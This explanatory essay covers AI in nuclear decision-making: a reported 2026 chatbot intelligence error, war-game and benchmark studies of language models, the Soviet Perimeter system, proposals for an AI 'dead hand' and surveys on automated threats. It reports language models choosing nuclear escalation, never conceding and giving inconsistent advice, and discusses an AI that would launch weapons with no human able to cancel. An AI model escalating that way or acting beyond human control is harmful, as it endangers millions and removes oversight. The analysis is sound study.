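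Misplaced trust in AI may already have affected intelligence work. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

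CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was carrying. The decision was about boarding a ship, not firing nuclear weapons, and people caught the mistake. They also had more time than a president would have with missiles apparently in flight. But the mistaken report reached operational planning before anyone stopped it. A similar mistake could persuade leaders that a nuclear-armed rival was preparing for war, and so make a later missile warning look more credible.

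### Language models in simulated crises

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, summarise reports or play a role. Several researchers have tested how such models act in imaginary nuclear crises. In February 2026 Payne, of King's College London, published a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, and each model played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

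At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side reduce its violence only 25% of the time.

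In games with no stated deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won none. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with deadlines. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. This matters for launch on warning, which also puts leaders under a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot be sure how much of the change the deadlines caused.

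The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and enough territory won the game. Payne also gave the models characters to play, including an "unpredictable" and "dramatic" premier with a high tolerance for risk. He replies that each model played both characters and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but weaker evidence that any of them would urge a real president to use nuclear weapons. An adviser's job is to explain what is known, what is doubtful and what could go wrong, and the leader can reject the advice, whereas a model told to play a leader has to pursue that leader's aims and nobody in the game can overrule it.

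Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August. They asked models to recommend a course of action to a named country. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about the spread or control of nuclear weapons. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. They put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

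In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use in under 2% of responses, and Claude never did. These rates are far below Payne's 95%, partly because a single nuclear strike at any point in a long game counted towards his figure. Differences in the rules and the role probably matter too, since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

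The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked only once would see a reasoned answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The advice also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of the models' recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and that they have no neutral standard for calling it bias.

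They also have no human answers for comparison, so experts might have disagreed just as much. The multiple-choice format left out options a good adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or privately messaging the other side. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, in a US–China war game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and would need to be tested with them.

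### What happens to the minutes gained

Software that processed warning data faster would give leaders more time to think only if nobody used the saved time for something else, and experience in conventional war suggests that somebody would. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to combine data and help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States used this speed to strike thousands of targets in a short time, which may have made military sense but did not give commanders more time to consider each decision.

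The same could happen in a crisis between nuclear powers, well before anyone detects a missile. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders might think that a nuclear strike was coming. An attack at machine speed would then have created the emergency, even though no AI was involved in nuclear command. If AI made submarines easier to find, leaders who feared losing theirs would also have less reason to wait out a doubtful warning.

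AI might save a president two or three minutes after a missile warning while shortening the crisis before it by hours or days. Leaders use that earlier time to telephone each other, question their intelligence reports and decide how likely an attack is. A government could protect some of this time by barring automatic attacks on satellites and other shared systems, and by requiring officers to spend any minutes saved in early warning on checking the raw data. The second rule would be hard to follow in an emergency, when the silo missiles were at risk and the warning came from a system that had never been wrong before.

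## Whether retaliation should ever be automatic

Leaders would feel less pressure to act on a doubtful warning if they were sure that their deaths in an attack would not prevent retaliation. A dead hand is a system meant to ensure such retaliation with little or no further human decision. The Soviet Union built the best-known one, Perimeter, and put it on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

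Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that from the late 1960s Soviet strategy relied on absorbing an attack and then firing the missiles that survived it. Somebody would have to order that launch after warheads had hit Moscow. American presidents addressed the same problem by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders insisted on control from the top and rejected such delegation, according to Blair (2014), so they dug deep bunkers and automated part of the retaliation.

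### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the communication links. This was not an order to fire, and Podvig thinks that leaders could have sent it fairly readily if they suspected an attack. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes what could follow:

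1. In a crisis, probably along with the preliminary command, the supreme commander authorises a command post to retaliate if it later loses contact with him.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring seismic shocks and other effects.
3. Equipment checks whether the supreme commander can still be reached.
4. If there have been explosions and he cannot be reached, the crew of the command post may order a launch with its own codes.
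5. Command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the unlocking codes.
6. Missiles in silos that receive the signal can launch without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet military tested the last steps of the launch sequence on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with people who designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, which looked like a routine test.

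### Whether a person still had to decide

Accounts differ most on the fourth step. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" but that everything else was automatic. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, went further in a 1992 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. He said that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets and that nobody needed to push a button. Another general told the same researchers that the Soviets had looked into automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and stopped developing them. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several interviewees nevertheless said the trigger had been deployed,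 for use only in a crisis.

A document from the time supports the general who said the work had stopped. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter already worked that way. According to the 2001 chapter, designers originally planned for the rockets to launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time, but dropped the plan because the stop order might fail. The command rockets don't show whether Perimeter was automatic, since the United States had very similar ones for passing on orders, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points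 out.

A human decision very probably remained in Perimeter, but it may have been a small one. An account on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground, with a checklist for confirming that the system was on, that they had lost all contact with the leadership, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had. The officers might have done what Petrov did in 1983 if they could refuse to fire, but if they had orders to fire once all three conditions held, they would have added little beyond checking the instruments. Perimeter also bypassed the local missile crews, who would otherwise have been the last people able to refuse.

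Perimeter's present state is uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it still works and "has even been improved", but that few missiles would be left for it to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, which quotes him, notes that he did not say how it had been improved. Podvig thinks today's procedures may differ in some respects from the Soviet ones but probably follow the same basic approach.

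### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system comes from Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shortening the time a president would have to respond. They cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive almost unseen and destroy parts of the command network before the main attack. An enemy might then believe that a first strike could prevent retaliation, and deterrence would fail.

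Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. War on the Rocks published their restatement of the proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in March 2024.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that their system would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of the "inbound threat". Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A system that launches in response to incoming missiles while the president is still alive is closer to automatic launch on warning than to a dead hand. It would also give up Perimeter's main safeguard, the requirement for actual explosions. Sunlight on clouds, which caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system in 1983, could not have met Perimeter's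 conditions.

### What could go wrong

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that warning time has shrunk so much. He points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it leaves more time, although its target is harder to predict. He adds that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can only reach the coast, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger but have been one for decades. His answer is good on Avangard and the torpedo but weaker on cruise missiles, because that vulnerability remains and he relies on dispersing leaders so that one strike cannot kill them all.

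His objection about data is harder to answer. Before a war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the links between them. A Go player can always see every piece, so the program Lowther and McGiffin mention, which mastered Go, never faced this problem. Designers would have to decide what the system should do when its data disappeared. If it treated the loss as a sign of attack, a broken link could help start a nuclear war, but if it waited for better evidence, it might fail in the kind of surprise attack it was meant to answer.

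Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces the risk of a false trigger. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off Perimeter, he said it was normally off. But a Central Committee official in the same interview said his department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. In a crisis like that, a dead hand could stay on for years, just when false alarms are most dangerous. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false warning of attack from the Russian system as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

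Automatic retaliation would also remove the option of doing nothing. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, go unanswered because they would have presumed it was an accident. A programmer could write that exception into the software, but would have to anticipate every other exception too. Lowther and McGiffin describe no way for a person to cancel a response after the system has chosen it, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

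Hackers could try to trigger an automatic retaliation system or to disable it before an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that the Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. It also cites war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who had a way into a rival's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack.

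Lowther and McGiffin anticipate some of these objections. They admit that AI's failures are "numerous" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repeated play, as it can learn Go. They think AI is better suited to detecting an attack and picking from prepared options than to unrestricted judgment. Their stated main concern is shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the United States chooses. These concessions make their position more moderate than the paper's title suggests, but don't explain how the system would avoid an irreversible mistake.

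### Other ways to survive the loss of leaders

A state that fears losing its leaders has at least four options:

| Option | Who decides to fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving forces | A leader or successor, after the attack | Nobody with authority may survive or be able to reach the forces |
| Delegation to officers | Officers, under authority given earlier | An officer may misjudge the situation or exceed that authority |
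| Launch on warning | The leader, within minutes | The warning may be false |
| Automation | The leader, in advance, by setting the conditions | The conditions may be met by mistake, with nobody to stop the launch |

Submarines on patrol make waiting out an attack before retaliating a strong option for the United States. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps the loss of the government. That is true, but an automatic reply would not stop the incoming warheads either. Either approach saves lives only if it deters the attack, and Lowther and McGiffin concede that stronger surviving forces could deter one. Relatively few surviving weapons may be enough for deterrence. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these would still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

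Weapons that survive an attack still need launch orders, and delegating authority can help provide them. Blair reported in 1993 that American commanders had held authority to retaliate since the 1950s if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were almost the same. Schwartz and Horowitz treat Perimeter as delegation too, since its crew received the power to launch. The Soviet and American solutions were therefore more alike than Blair's contrast suggests, although the Soviet crew depended more on machines and had less room for judgment.

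O'Brien's suggestions include mobile command posts, duplicate communications and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Another is the "letter of last resort", which gives a submarine commander the leader's instructions in case the government is destroyed. The commander could spend days checking whether that had happened. A dead hand would add something to these measures only if weapons and communication links survived but nobody with authority to use the weapons did. That is unlikely for a country with submarines at sea and several people able to give orders. A state with a few land-based missiles and a single leader would have more reason to worry about it.

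### Why an automatic threat may be easier to believe

Automation may also appeal to governments because it could make their nuclear threats more believable. If two countries can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which leaves the decision to the other driver. A leader who hands a launch decision to a computer does something similar by giving up the chance to reconsider.

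A threat can work even if it will probably not be carried out. Suppose that a country compares only expected costs. Giving in would cost it C, a nuclear strike would cost N, and defying the threat would bring a strike with probability *p*. It should give in if:

*p* × N > C

If a nuclear strike is twenty times as bad as giving in, any probability of a strike above 5% makes giving in the better choice. Schelling called deliberately creating such a risk a "threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, one of two climbers roped together can put pressure on the other by moving closer to the edge without jumping.

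A commitment to automatic retaliation works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. Belyakov's 1985 proposal therefore included telling the adversary about the automatic system. But a rival cannot see from outside whether a computer really has the final say, and a leader who keeps a secret off switch can still stop the retaliation. An off switch makes an automatic system safer but its threat less convincing. It is also dangerous for both sides to commit before either learns what the other has done, as in a game of chicken where both drivers throw away their steering wheels unseen and then crash.

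### Testing the idea on politicians and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. He then threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses them. In one version of this threat, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, AI launches automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

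In the first study, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, against 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Being explicit therefore had a clear effect even without automation. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
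|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change (0.6 points) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | up | no clear change | up 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | up over 13 points | up | no clear change (1.6 points) |

The first public study told participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed this stronger wording from the later two. Each participant in the public studies read one of the two explicit threats, while the politicians read both in random order.

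The politicians thought an automatic strike and one ordered by Putin were equally likely, at about 39%, yet their support for crossing his line was about 9 percentage points lower when the strike would be automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for a machine, or that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study tested neither explanation, and with 117 people the result could be partly chance. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That summary is too strong, since each effect was unclear in one of the three studies.

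The accident results complicate the theory. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to give in. But they asked about accidents that would happen even if NATO obeyed, and a risk that remains after obeying is a poor reason to obey. If *q* is that risk, the earlier condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*) × N > C

In the first study, automation increased opposition to crossing the line, with 20% of people strongly opposed under the automatic threat and 10.9% under the other. This reasoning doesn't predict that increase, because automation raised *p* and *q* by about the same amount. People may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO backed down, or they may have been frightened by a machine with nuclear weapons. The politicians saw no greater risk of accident, perhaps because they had more faith in military testing.

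Survey answers can show which features of a threat catch people's attention, but they are much weaker evidence of what a prime minister would do with intelligence reports, allies on the telephone and lives at stake. Most members of parliament would not make that decision, though their opinions could limit the person who did. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automatic version, that the system was on, which might be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis. The studies tested only the people receiving the threat, so they cannot show whether a Russian leader would risk giving up control.

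### From deterrence to aggression

Perimeter was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and Schwartz and Horowitz call it "fundamentally *defensive*". The system in their scenario has a similar design, with sensors, a rule and a launch order, but it protects an invasion. A government could change the trigger from nuclear explosions on its own soil to NATO aircraft over a country it had just occupied. NATO would then be responsible for avoiding a nuclear war by not confronting the occupier.

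It is doubtful that this would work. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. The attempt failed, and sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite it as evidence. But Pakistan had no automatic launch system, so the case does not show what automation would add. Explicit threats also had a drawback in the first British study, where they increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. However, a rival's new weapons take years to arrive, and a leader trying to hold captured territory may care more about the next few weeks.
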